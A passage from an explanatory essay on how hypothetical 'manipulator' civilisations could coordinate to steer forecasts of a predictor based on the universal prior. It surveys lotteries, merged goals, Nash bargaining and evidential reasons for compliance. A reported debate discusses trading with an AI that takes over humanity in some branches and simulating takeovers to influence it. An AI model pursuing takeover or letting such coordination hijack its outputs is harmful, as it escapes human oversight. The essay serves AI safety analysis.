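Statistics might also give a manipulator a good estimate of how many universes produce rivals but no idea how many of those rivals would coordinate. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's main research programme, is designed for this kind of partial knowledge. It lets an agent keep a set of probability distributions instead of guessing about the unknown part, and choose the policy with the best worst case across that set. Kosoy gives the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a known kind of pattern and whose odd-numbered bits are a mystery. If an ordinary reasoner treats the odd bits as coin flips when two-thirds of them are zeros, it might also fail to learn the pattern in the even bits.

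But such caution could prevent a compromise. If a manipulator can't rule out that its rivals will never return a concession, then in the worst case anything it concedes is lost for nothing. A manipulator that judges policies by their worst case would therefore keep all its influence for itself. Kosoy says in the interview with Filan that she doesn't yet have a good solution for situations with several such agents.

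### Treating oneself as a sample

A civilisation already has one example to study, which is itself. A commenter on the forum post *acausal normalcy* describes their own values as "one sample among countless samples" for inferring what values exist across the universe. The commenter concludes that their actions should depend only slightly on their own values, and mostly on the whole distribution of values, as far as they can infer it, the distribution of resources, and what they are especially well placed to do for others.

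A civilisation can't learn much about that distribution from its own values, which are only one sample. Suppose it can think of 99 possible value systems and has no idea how common each is, so it treats every way of dividing the population among them as equally likely. After counting itself as a sample, it should expect 2% of civilisations to share its values and 1% to hold each of the other 98. It has learned that its own values are probably more common than it thought, but not which of the other 98 are more common than the rest.

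The sample might not be representative either. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk blog post about this kind of cooperation, gives the example of a world where all evolved intelligent beings hold the same values. Its inhabitants would struggle to guess what anyone else might want. A manipulator that evolved under unusual physics could have the same problem.

A civilisation may learn more about whether others coordinate by examining its own reasoning. Xu suggests that how humans reason about the universal prior is evidence of how civilisations elsewhere will reason about it. So a manipulator that has thought of compromising has some evidence that others have thought of it too, whatever they want.

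But that inference is easy to misuse. CLR uses the term "superrationalizing" for the mistake of believing that you follow one rule when a different one guides your behaviour. Suppose a civilisation has popular values, so a crude compromise would favour it. It decides not to think hard about minority values, and expects everyone else to be equally careless. The others have no such reason to be careless, because their values aren't popular. The civilisation should have asked whether the others shared its reason for the choice.

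### The cost of singling out a partner

A party with good statistics about its possible partners may still be unable to tell which one it is dealing with. This problem came up in an online debate about whether distant civilisations could trade with a hostile AI to get it to spare humanity. The plan assumed that physics produces many branches of history, and that humans keep control in some while AI takes over in others. Humans who kept control would offer resources in their own branch to the kind of AI that spares humans in other branches.

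One participant objected that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to compensate. They could invent any number of plausible ones, but very few would match an AI that really takes over somewhere. The participant compared this to gas that started in the corner of a box and then spread through it. It's easy to write down a plausible arrangement of the particles, but very few such arrangements would lead the particles back to the corner if time ran backwards. The participant argued that the compensation available to a particular AI falls exponentially with the number of bits the survivors still need to identify it.

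Suppose they have a million units of some resource to offer, and 20 bits of uncertainty remain. They have to divide the offer among 2^20 candidates, which leaves slightly less than one unit for each. With 30 bits, each candidate gets less than a thousandth of a unit.

The plan's defender replied that the survivors didn't need to identify anyone. Suppose humans keep control in half of the branches, and the survivors in each of these simulate two AI takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that can't tell whether its takeover is real should put the chance of being in a simulation at two-thirds, so it has reason to do what the simulators reward. The simulated AIs don't have to match the real ones, because surprising details of the AI's world would be just as surprising in a simulation. The objector answered that the simulators have 2^N candidates to choose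 from, where N is the number of bits of uncertainty, so any given AI is very unlikely to be among those they run. They never agreed, and arranged a $100 bet on what a panel of judges would say.

Manipulators who target the same predictor can avoid much of this problem. If the user's decision promotes the compromise values, everyone whose goals are part of the compromise benefits, including parties that nobody identified individually. So a manipulator doesn't have to direct benefits to any particular universe, and only has to know roughly how influence is divided among different goals.

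The universal prior also gives the least weight to the partners that are hardest to find. A universe that takes 20 more bits to specify is about a million times harder to pick out and has about a millionth of the weight, so a compromise that leaves it out loses very little. But a million such universes can together have as much weight as a single simple one. If their inhabitants wanted similar things, statistics would still help the other manipulators find out what those were, but the compromise could hardly include them if they wanted a million different things.

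Some goals are also much harder to guess than others. CLR expects many civilisations to know about simple, elegant value systems, such as versions of utilitarianism, and only a few to know about parochial ones. It suggests cooperating mostly with the value systems one knows best, since this makes it more likely that completely alien civilisations will do the same. A manipulator with a goal peculiar to its own history, such as building monuments to its founders, might get nothing from such an arrangement, however much weight it had.

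A common target helps manipulators only if they know that it is common. Each manipulator looks for predictors whose languages favour its own universe, and two manipulators may draw up different lists. They can bargain only over predictors that appear on both lists. But each must research which predictors to target anyway to have any influence, so comparing the predictors' languages adds little work.

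### How doubt reduces the gains

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) calculates how uncertainty about partners affects the gains from cooperating. Its model has a very large number of parties in separate universes, each with a type that covers both what the party values and what it can do. A party doesn't have to identify specific partners, but it does need to estimate how likely another party is to belong to a given type.

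In one example, two types are equally common, and each party has one unit of resources to divide between its own values and the other type's. The benefit is the square root of the amount spent, so the first resources spent on a goal do the most good. Each party assigns probability p to any other party being of its own type. Under a standard bargaining rule, every party then gives the same fraction of its resources to the other type's values.

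Take p = 75%. Without a compromise, every party spends everything on its own values. The expected benefit to each type, per party elsewhere, is 0.75 × √1 = 0.75. Under the compromise, each party spends 90% on its own values and 10% on the other type's, so the expected benefit is

0.75 × √0.9 + 0.25 × √0.1 = 0.712 + 0.079 = 0.791

This is a gain of 5.4%. If p had been 50%, the parties would have divided their resources equally and gained 41%. In general,

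gain = √(p² + (1 − p)²) / p − 1

When the chance of meeting the other type is already small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". A party that doubts its partner exists expects less from the partner's help, and the partner gives less help because it has the same doubts.

The decline is slower if benefits grow with the logarithm of the amount spent, because the first few units of resources then achieve far more than later ones. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to both cases, with a billion units per party in the logarithmic case.

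| Chance that another party is of the other type | Resources given to the other type (square root) | Gain (square root) | Gain (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

Doubt about whether others coordinate can have the same effect if it is greater for one type than for another. Doubt that applies equally to every type doesn't change whether cooperating is worthwhile, as long as there are enough parties. Suppose a party thinks the two types are equally common, but expects 90% of its own type to coordinate and only 30% of the other. Among the parties it expects to coordinate, its own type outnumbers the other by 45 to 15, or three to one. If the other type has the mirror-image view, the situation is the same as when p = 75%.

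Being rare does less harm than these figures suggest if everyone agrees about who is rare. In another of Treutlein's examples with similar diminishing returns, both types believe that three-quarters of all parties belong to type 1. The compromise raises type 1's expected benefit from 0.75 to 0.92 and type 2's from 0.25 to 0.39, so the rarer type gains proportionally more. The losses in the table arise because each type thinks its own kind is more common than the other type thinks it is.

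Treating oneself as a sample produces that disagreement. With two possible types and no other information, a party that counts itself as a sample should assign a two-thirds chance to another party sharing its type. In the square-root example, this cuts the gain from 41% to 12%. Metacosmology would do better here, because manipulators that all calculated the same population statistics would arrive at the same beliefs, whatever they valued.

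These figures don't carry over directly to manipulators. Treutlein assumes all parties start from the same prior, and warns that dropping this assumption might reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely. Manipulators whose universes favour different programming languages might well start from different priors. Treutlein also assumes each party's contribution to a goal adds to everyone else's. But manipulators compete for shares of one forecast, so the value of one party's effort depends on how hard the others push.

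The number of parties matters too. When the population is very large, Treutlein can ignore what a party does for itself in its own universe and count only what it expects from everyone else. He says it is unclear what happens when there are as many types as parties. That would be the case if only ten manipulators had enough weight to matter and each wanted something different.

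## Dividing the value: lots, assigned decisions and merged goals

Manipulators who have identified one another and know roughly what each wants still have to divide their influence, and each has to work out the same division alone. They could draw lots for the right to act, give each decision to whoever cares about it most, or replace their separate goals with a merged one.

### Drawing lots

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu imagines 100 civilisations, each in a different universe, with equal influence over a decision and different preferences about it. Each has a 1% chance of trying to steer the decision and otherwise stays out, so each gets a hundredth of the resources in expectation. Xu thinks this might be a good deal for all of them if the resources are vast enough.

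Xu doesn't calculate how often the lottery would produce a single winner. If each civilisation makes its own independent draw, the odds are:

- nobody acts: 0.99^100 = 36.6%
- exactly one acts: 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99 = 37.0%
- two or more act: the remaining 26.4%

So the influence goes unused in more than a third of cases, and at least two winners interfere with each other in more than a quarter. Even if those winners could share the influence without loss, each civilisation would expect 0.63% of it instead of 1%. Raising each civilisation's chance of acting to 3% would cut the unused cases to 5%, but two or more would then act 80% of the time.

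*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) describes a similar puzzle. A trillionaire writes to 20 people who reason alike and can't communicate. If exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. The best each can do is to reply with a probability of one quarter, which gives them a 20% chance of success. But if each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back, each person can resolve before looking to reply only if the number is from 1 to 5, and they succeed every time. They have to settle on the same five numbers without discussion, but 1 to 5 is a more obvious choice than, say, 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12.

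Manipulators could number themselves by listing their universes in order of program length in the user's language. They would then all need to see the same draw. Treutlein notes that randomising in separate universes would naturally give independent results, unless some random device were correlated across them.

Independent draws also have a problem specific to the universal prior. The prior sums over all programs, including those that run the same universe with different outcomes for its chance events. If a civilisation uses a physical random draw with a 1% chance of acting, it acts in 1% of these versions, so its attempt has 1% of its full weight. If all 100 civilisations do this, their weights all shrink by the same factor, and they still push the forecast in different directions. As when the ten manipulators all cut their effort, this saves resources but barely changes anyone's share,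 provided that their combined weight stays far above the intended model's.

The civilisations have to compute the draw from the decision at stake so that there is only one winner. For example, they could take the user's data up to some point before the decision, scramble them by a fixed rule and reduce the result to a number from 1 to 100. Nobody could predict the number without simulating the user, but every civilisation that ran the simulation would get the same one. The winner would then act with its full weight while the others stayed out. Over 10,000 such decisions, each civilisation would win about 100 times, usually between 80 and 120. This nearly even split matters to a civilisation with diminishing returns, which would rather have a certain hundredth of the prize than a 1% chance of all of it.

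The civilisations would still need the same scrambling rule and the same list. If one leaves out the 40th universe, it will give every later universe the wrong number, and some draws will produce two winners or none.

### Giving each decision to whoever cares most

A lottery takes no account of how much the winner cares about the decision. But civilisations with different values care about different decisions, as Xu noted, so they could exchange them. In this invented example, the numbers show how much two equally powerful parties value control of two decisions:

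| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 10 | 2 |
| Party B | 3 | 9 |

If they draw lots for each decision at even odds, both expect 6. If A takes decision 1 and B takes decision 2, A gets 10 and B gets 9. They can see that this is better without comparing A's units with B's, because they only need to know that A cares five times as much about decision 1 as about decision 2, while B cares three times as much about decision 2 as about decision 1.

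The exchange is harder if both parties care more about the same decision. Suppose B's values are 8 and 4 instead of 3 and 9. Giving decision 2 to B still makes sense because A cares so little about it, but B would get only 4 when it could expect 6 from the lottery. B needs compensation, such as a one-in-three chance of controlling decision 1 as well. Each party then expects 6.67.

One of Oesterheld's rules of thumb for cooperating with distant civilisations is to act for whichever prominent value system has the most at stake in a decision. Another is to give extra attention to rare chances to promote a goal, because those who hold that goal would otherwise have little reason to take part. A manipulator that cares about only one kind of decision in a thousand should control that kind, even if some other manipulators have a moderate interest in it.

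But comparing the parties' stakes requires a common unit, which the simple exchange didn't need. Exchanges are also impossible if a single decision settles the user's whole future, since nothing else is left to trade.

### A single merged goal

Even for a single decision, there may be an option that suits several parties. Suppose the user is about to choose a program to run. A and B each have a favourite program, which is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other. A third program, designed to serve both goals, is worth 0.8 to A and 0.7 to B. An even lottery between the two favourites gives each party an expected value of 0.5, so both would prefer the third program.

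To pick such options consistently, the parties need a rule for trading one goal against another. The usual proposal is a weighted sum:

U = λ_A × u_A + λ_B × u_B

Here u_A and u_B measure how good an outcome is for A and B, and the λs are fixed bargaining weights, separate from the weights that programs have in the universal prior.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the reason for using a sum. Suppose that each party maximises expected utility, and that the merged goal does too. Suppose also that whenever every party likes one gamble at least as much as another, the merged goal ranks it at least as high. Then the merged goal must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Oesterheld mentions that Harsanyi's 1955 proof contained an error, but others have since published correct proofs. The theorem does not determine the weights, so a party could satisfy it by putting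 all the weight on its own goal.

If different parties use different weights, though, they waste some of the gains. Suppose A and B each have one unit of resources in their own universe, and each goal gains the square root of what each party spends on it. If both spend everything on their own goals, each gets 1. Now suppose they agree to compromise, but each counts its own goal double. A maximises 2u_A + u_B, which leads it to spend 0.8 on its own goal and 0.2 on B's. B does the reverse, so each gets

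√0.8 + √0.2 = 0.894 + 0.447 = 1.34

With equal weights they would have divided their resources evenly, as in Treutlein's square-root example, and both would have got 1.41.

The loss arises because the last bit of resources each agent spends on its own goal, in its own universe, would do the other agent twice as much good. If both shift a little spending towards the other's goal, both gain. They can keep gaining this way until the trade-off rate between the two goals is the same in both universes, which means that both agents are maximising the same weighted sum of the two goals.

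Oesterheld was only "moderately confident" that biased weights always waste something, and had no formal proof. Treutlein later proved that parties using different weights miss possible gains if their contributions add together and their trade-off curves are smooth. At a kink in a curve, slightly different weights can lead to the same choice, so nothing is lost.

The proof doesn't cover manipulators, because their contributions don't simply add up, but they have an even simpler reason to use the same weights. Parties with the same merged goal want the user to receive the same forecast, so all their influence supports it. If their weights differ so that A's merged goal favours one program and B's favours another, they push against each other again.

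### Choosing the weights

Oesterheld uses an example of three people who own cakes to illustrate the difficulty of choosing weights. They can send each other any amount of cake but can't communicate, and each person's enjoyment is proportional to the amount they eat.

| | Preference | Owns at first | After one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Vanilla counts double | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla |
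| Player 2 | Strawberry counts four times as much | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
| Player 3 | Likes both equally | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla |

The exchange makes all three better off, but so would infinitely many other exchanges. Even if the players know they think alike, player 1 can't tell how much vanilla to expect in return for sending player 2 some strawberry cake.

A weighted sum doesn't solve this problem. It gives all the cake of each flavour to the player with the highest weighted value for that flavour. With two flavours and three players, somebody gets nothing unless two weighted values are equal. Oesterheld concludes that no choice of weights reliably makes all three better off. Manipulators would face the same problem if they valued influence in proportion to the amount they had. If ten of them shared three kinds of decision, at least seven would get nothing unless there was a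 tie.

Giving everyone's utilities equal weight in a sum has no definite meaning until the parties choose units. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 leaves its preferences between gambles unchanged, but it also multiplies that agent's influence over the sum by 100. So the parties first have to normalise their utilities, which means putting them on a common scale.

One way to merge goals is to give each party's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. Oesterheld objects that some parties would then do worse than with no compromise. A millionaire who joins a beggar on these terms devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets little back. The same problem can arise between agents with equal resources. Suppose one cares mainly about a state of affairs that is hardly ever attainable, while the other divides all outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions make a large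 difference to the second agent's score and almost none to the first's, so the merged goal nearly always favours the second, and the first has no reason to accept it.

Another method scales each party's utilities so that they vary equally across the available options. Treutlein reports that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defended this method in 2020 by showing that it gives everyone equal voting power under strong assumptions about what the voters don't know. He objects that it can also leave a party worse off. In his example, party 1 can give up 1 unit to provide party 2 with 3, and party 2 can do nothing for party 1 beyond what it would do anyway. Both parties' utilities vary by the same amount, so under the merged goal party 1 makes the sacrifice and gets nothing in return. The example is rather one-sided, since no compromise could have benefited party 1. Treutlein leaves open how often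 the method fails when everyone could gain.

Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. He admits that this is underspecified, since the gain could be measured against no compromise at all or against one that everyone except the party in question joins. He also thinks that a party that brings more resources should probably gain more. Comparing gains still requires a common unit, but the wrong unit does less damage here because nobody loses by joining, though some parties may gain more than they should.

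### The Nash bargaining solution

A rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950 avoids the need for a common unit. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no bargain, and chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the gains:

(x_A − d_A) × (x_B − d_B)

Here x is what a party gets from the bargain and d is what it gets without one. Multiplying A's utilities by 100 makes every product 100 times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

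The Nash solution is the only rule that leaves no possible gains unclaimed, treats parties in identical positions alike, and gives the same result when units change or unchosen options are removed. Treutlein thinks these properties might lead many civilisations to settle on it independently. He adds that economists have also derived it from models of haggling, and that his literature searches found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival. But he acknowledges that Nash's fame and early publication may account for some of the difference. A rule's popularity among human economists is also weak evidence about what would occur to beings in another universe.

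Suppose that A's program is three bits shorter than B's, so A has eight times B's weight in the universal prior. Control of the predictor is worth 1 to each of them, and fighting over it costs each 0.1. If influence is proportional to weight, A gets 8/9 − 0.1 = 0.789 from a fight and B gets 1/9 − 0.1 = 0.011. By not fighting they save 0.2 between them. The product of their gains is largest when each gets half of the saving:

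| A's share | B's share | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.0085 |
| 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.161 | 0.039 | 0.0063 |

They therefore divide the prize 8/9 to 1/9, in proportion to their weights.

The result is different if the predictor follows only the heavier hypothesis. A then wins any fight and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while B loses 0.1. If they avoid the fight and share the saving equally, A gets the whole prize and B gets nothing, which is no better for B than staying out.

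B could lose its share even when influence is proportional to weight, because it gains so little from fighting. If a fight reduced each party's payoff by 0.12, B would lose 0.009 overall by taking part, so it would do better to stay out. A would then have the predictor to itself without a fight and have no reason to offer B anything.

B might still get an offer if A believed that B would fight at a loss. Nash later studied bargains in which each side chooses the most useful threat as its disagreement point. In an example from Treutlein, two parties would get 3 each without a bargain. One threatens to accept 2 to push the other down to −3. Compared with this threat point, the resulting bargain gives the threatened party 5.5 more and the other 2.75 more. The threatened party therefore ends up with 5.5 − 3 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would have had without any threat or bargain. Treutlein doubts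 that threats matter much in evidential cooperation, where nobody makes them explicitly, but leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

### From a bargain to weights

A and B can both do better than dividing control if they can use the program that serves both goals. From the same disagreement point (0.789 for A and 0.011 for B), the Nash solution is a lottery that picks A's favourite program 46% of the time and the shared program 54% of the time. A expects 0.893 and B expects 0.375. Dividing control would give them 0.889 and 0.111, so A gains slightly and B gets more than three times as much.

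The weights in the merged goal follow from this outcome. When the choice switches from A's favourite to the shared program, A loses 0.2 and B gains 0.7. The lottery can be best only if those two amounts count equally in the merged goal, so A's utility must have 3.5 times the weight of B's. With the universal prior's ratio of 8 to 1, A's favourite would always win and B would get nothing. With equal weights, the shared program would always win and A would get 0.8, hardly more than it gets from a fight.

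At 3.5 to 1, the two programs score exactly the same under the merged goal, so it doesn't determine how often to choose each. The parties have to remember the 46% and 54% from the bargain and draw lots with those probabilities.

Ties can also cause trouble when parties act separately. In one of Treutlein's examples, the fair outcome gives each of two parties 1, and many pairs of actions would produce it. Suppose one party chooses an action that gives the first party 2 and the second −1, while the other chooses one that gives each party 0.5. These actions could each have been part of the fair outcome, but together they give the first party 2.5 and the second −0.5. Treutlein expects such exact ties to be rare in practice, and thinks the even division would stand out if one occurred.

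### Who counts as a party

The Nash solution depends on how many parties there are. Treutlein considers three players, two with the same goal, who have one unit of extra value to share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the main alternative to Nash's, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, and here it divides the extra value equally between the two goals. The Nash solution gives two-thirds to the goal that two players share, which Treutlein considers more reasonable.

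But a universe containing two nations with the same goal could then claim a larger share than if the nations had merged. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten developed a version that avoids this by raising each party's gain to the power of the prior probability of that party's type. Splitting a party in two then makes no difference, because each half has half the probability.

For manipulators, a natural choice of probability would be their weight in the universal prior. In the example where A and B divide the prize, A's exponent would be 8/9 and B's 1/9, so A would take eight-ninths of the 0.2 they save by not fighting. A would end up with 0.967 of the prize and B with 0.033, compared with 0.11 for B under the equal version of the rule. There are respectable arguments for both versions, but parties that choose different ones will make incompatible demands and may end up fighting after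 all.

Some parties may also prefer an agreement with fewer members. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players each get 3 if they act alone. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two can get 5 each by leaving the third out. A group of manipulators with simple universes could similarly exclude a newcomer whose weight added almost nothing.

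Treutlein proves that when the parties' contributions add together, there is always an outcome that no group would want to abandon, provided each group assumes the worst about which agreements the outsiders might make among themselves. But such an outcome may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his example, three parties acting alone get 5, 5 and 15. The third gets 15 because it benefits from the separate goals that the other two pursue. Those two can get 8 each by switching to a goal they share, which reduces the third party's total to 5. No outcome gives the third party its original 15 and also gives the other two enough to stop them from leaving.

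Manipulators probably can't assume that refusing to bargain will preserve the influence they had before, since any group that combines its influence over a forecast reduces everyone else's.

### Bargaining before the facts are known

A party's disagreement point and the gains it can offer both depend on facts it may not know yet. Oesterheld uses another cake example to argue for bargaining early. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. Tomorrow each can press one of two buttons on a machine that makes only one flavour. One button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20% more to the other agent. Today neither agent knows which flavour the machine makes.

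Suppose the smaller amount is one cake and the two flavours are equally likely. The agents could agree today to maximise the plain sum of their utilities, or wait and choose weights once they know the flavour. The table shows what they get if the machine makes vanilla.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | What each expects today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights chosen tomorrow, to equalise the two scales | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
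| Weights chosen today | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Both do best in expectation by fixing the weights today and keeping to them, even though one of them will get nothing. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit early and that learning more before a bargain can be harmful. By the same reasoning, A and B would gain by settling their weights before either worked out whose universe was simpler, provided each had something to offer the other.

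Lukas Gloor, who wrote the CLR post on cooperation heuristics, is sceptical of such a commitment. People usually have some idea of whether they would win or lose from it before they have thought about it carefully. Someone who commits because they feel good about their chances can't expect others who lack that feeling to commit as well. A civilisation with very simple physics may suspect its position is strong long before it calculates its weight in anyone's prior.

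### Doubts about putting it into practice

Gloor has wider doubts about calculating a merged goal, and asks his human readers not to attempt it. In the ideal procedure he describes, a reasoner maximises a weighted sum of the goals of everyone who cooperates, with the weights set so that everyone gains equally if all adopt them. The weights are hard to set. The reasoner has to work out the best actions for every value system in every situation, then predict what all the parties would do under provisional weights, including any mistakes they would make. It then has to add up the benefits to each goal, adjust the weights and repeat the process.

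Manipulators with billions of years of computing time are better able to do this, but more computation doesn't remove the circularity. The right weights depend on what the parties will do, which depends on the weights they choose.

Small failures would also affect some parties more than others. If all parties do things that are good according to the merged goal, but seldom the best thing available, widely shared goals will still do well, while goals that are hard to promote may get no help. Gloor imagines a group he calls Complicatedists, whose goal is hard to promote. They work on popular causes and trust that someone better placed to promote their goal will notice the chance. But if even the Complicatedists never look for opportunities to help rare goals, they have little reason to expect that others will.

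He is also wary of lotteries. If a person agrees to make some sacrifice when a die shows six five times in a row, but wouldn't actually do it, the agreement gives them no reason to expect that others will keep theirs. The chance of such a run is 1 in 7,776, so people may never discover that they wouldn't have kept their commitment.

Gloor still sees some hope if everyone sincerely tries to be impartial, since mistakes should then be as likely to favour any given goal as to harm it. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that shortcuts predictably favour popular goals. Oesterheld thinks a formal solution isn't necessary, because people manage most negotiations with ordinary intuitions about fairness. But humans acquired those intuitions by dealing with other humans, and manipulators in different universes may share no such intuitions.

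### Goals that resist merging

Two agents with directly opposed goals gain little from merging them. If A wants as much of something as possible and B wants as little as possible, then B's utility is −u wherever A's is u, and the weighted sum is (λ_A − λ_B) × u. The merged goal is therefore the goal of whichever agent has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the merged goal ranks all outcomes equally. The two agents can still save resources by not fighting, and they can draw lots, but no outcome exists that both prefer to a fair lottery.

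Some goals have absolute priorities. A party might refuse any increase in suffering, however small, for any amount of art. No finite weights can represent this, and it breaks one of the assumptions behind Harsanyi's theorem. Oesterheld suggests counting only such a party's highest priority, because under uncertainty almost every action has some chance of affecting it. That makes the sum workable, but it leaves out everything else the party cares about. Goals without an upper limit are a problem for the method that gives each party's best outcome a score of 1, because they have no best outcome.

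Other goals depend on what happens across all the universes together. Oesterheld's example is an agent that wants somebody, somewhere, to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but has no use for a second proof. The value of a proof in one universe then depends on whether there is a proof in another. The same is true of goals about average happiness or, perhaps, biodiversity. Treutlein leaves such goals out of many of his results because he assumes that the total value is the sum of the parties' contributions. Oesterheld warns against leaving them out of the compromise itself, because a party that excludes awkward goals makes it more likely that others will exclude its own.

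Parties with such goals may need to draw lots as well as merge their goals. Oesterheld imagines a way of reprogramming parts of the multiverse that would take a great deal of research to find, but that only one civilisation needs to discover. The merged goal specifies how to use the discovery but not who should look for it, so each civilisation decides at random whether to join the search. The one that succeeds may then be tempted to stop compromising and use the discovery for itself.

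## Why anyone would keep an agreement that cannot be enforced

The parties live in separate universes, so they can't catch or punish a manipulator that breaks the bargain, and it never learns whether they kept their side. Governments keep treaties partly because they fear what the other side will do if it discovers a violation. Manipulators would need a different reason to comply. A party might treat its own compliance as evidence that the others comply. It might bind itself to a conditional promise that the others can discover by studying the party. Or it might suspect that it lives in a simulation, where its behaviour would have ordinary causal effects on whoever runs the simulation.

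### Compliance as evidence

In the invented contest between ten manipulators, each nets 5.99 points if all of them make a full effort and 7.98 if all of them halve their effort. If only one halves its effort, it nets 3.26, and if only one makes a full effort while the rest halve theirs, it nets 14.15.

A causal decision theorist would therefore make a full effort, but an evidential one compares what it should expect after each choice. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the other nine act as a bloc, so that either all of them hold back or none does. Suppose also that if this manipulator makes a full effort, there is a 10% chance that the bloc holds back anyway. A full effort is then worth

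0.1 × 14.15 + 0.9 × 5.99 = 6.81

Let q be the chance that the bloc holds back if this manipulator does. Holding back is worth 7.98q + 3.26(1 − q), which is more than 6.81 only if q is above about 75%. So the manipulator's choice has to be strong enough evidence to raise the chance that the bloc holds back from 10% to over 75%. If the nine decide separately, each with the same probabilities, the threshold is about 79%.

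The next table shows how the threshold depends on what the others would do anyway. The last column is for the better bargain, in which everyone cuts effort to 5% and nets 9.6 points.

| Chance that the others hold back if this manipulator doesn't | Chance needed if it does (half effort) | Chance needed if it does (5% effort) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 61% |
| 5% | 66% | 93% |
| 10% | 75% | impossible |
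| 20% | 92% | impossible |
| 25% | impossible | impossible |

A manipulator therefore has less reason to comply if it expects its rivals to hold back regardless. If the chance of that is above about 24%, it does better to cheat, even if they would certainly match its restraint. The better bargain is also harder to keep, because a lone cheat would take 68% of the forecast from nine rivals who were making little effort to influence it.

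### Why large numbers don't help here

Supporters of evidential cooperation usually answer worries about weak correlations by pointing to the number of agents involved. Oesterheld starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the term "superrationality". Twenty people who think alike each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking to one another. Cooperating adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and defecting adds $5 to one's own. Cooperating pays if it raises the chance that each of the other 19 cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,001 players, the threshold falls to a quarter of a percentage point.

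A large universe could contain far more players than that. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents ignore this kind of reasoning, but that a billion others do not, and that one agent's cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate. If that agent cooperates, it should expect 10 million more cooperators. He distinguishes this from Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward dominates a decision, because with so many nearly independent chances, some extra cooperation is almost certain.

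Free riders don't matter in his calculation either. Suppose an agent can create b units of value for its own goals, or b′ units for each of k cooperators chosen at random. If all the cooperators decide alike, helping others is better whenever k × b′ is more than b, however many agents defect.

Neither point carries over to manipulators competing for one forecast. Each new player in Hofstadter's game brings more money, but each new manipulator reduces everyone's share. With 100 manipulators instead of ten, and the points deducted for effort scaled down to match the smaller shares, the 75% threshold rises to about 80%. Free riders also directly reduce what the others gain by holding back. Suppose that some of the ten always make a full effort, while the rest are certain to decide alike. If eight hold back, each of them nets 6.3 points, compared with 5.99 in an all-out contest. If only seven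 do, each nets 5.7, so three free riders are enough to make holding back worse than fighting.

### Strangers and contrarians

Some people suspect that their choices correlate only with those of near-copies, who would share most of their goals and so leave little to bargain about. Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection because two agents can both follow evidential decision theory while having different goals and estimating probabilities differently. He grants that he can't be definite without an agreed formal theory. His reply makes correlation between agents that aren't near-copies plausible, but it doesn't establish how strong the correlation would be, and the contest requires a shift of about 65 percentage points.

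Another worry is that the correlation might be negative, so that one party's restraint makes the others more likely to fight. Oesterheld imagines learning that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, which would presumably raise your estimate of how many others do. Negative correlation within a group is also limited, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. He expresses this limit through covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), where n is the number of agents. For ten agents, the lower limit is −1/36.

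A manipulator might try to exploit negative correlation by reprogramming itself to do the opposite of its rivals, hoping that its defection would make them cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this would fail. If its choices were unconnected to theirs to begin with, reprogramming would add nothing to simply defecting. If they were positively connected, it should expect the others to reprogram themselves too.

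### An equilibrium that allows for correlation

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others' choices stay fixed. The contest's only Nash equilibrium is for all ten to make a full effort. Treutlein argues that Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard for agents who treat their choices as evidence. He instead uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is a shared belief about how everyone's actions are correlated. Under that belief, every action a player might take must be the best one for that player, given what taking it would indicate about the others' actions.

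The definition gives every action some probability and lets the probabilities of unused actions shrink towards zero, because nothing can be inferred from an event with zero probability. In the contest, all ten manipulators might believe that there is a 99.9% chance that everyone holds back and a 0.1% chance that everyone makes a full effort. A manipulator then expects 7.98 from holding back but only 5.99 from a full effort, since under this belief the others make a full effort whenever it does. Holding back remains better however small the 0.1% becomes, so restraint by all ten is a dependency equilibrium.

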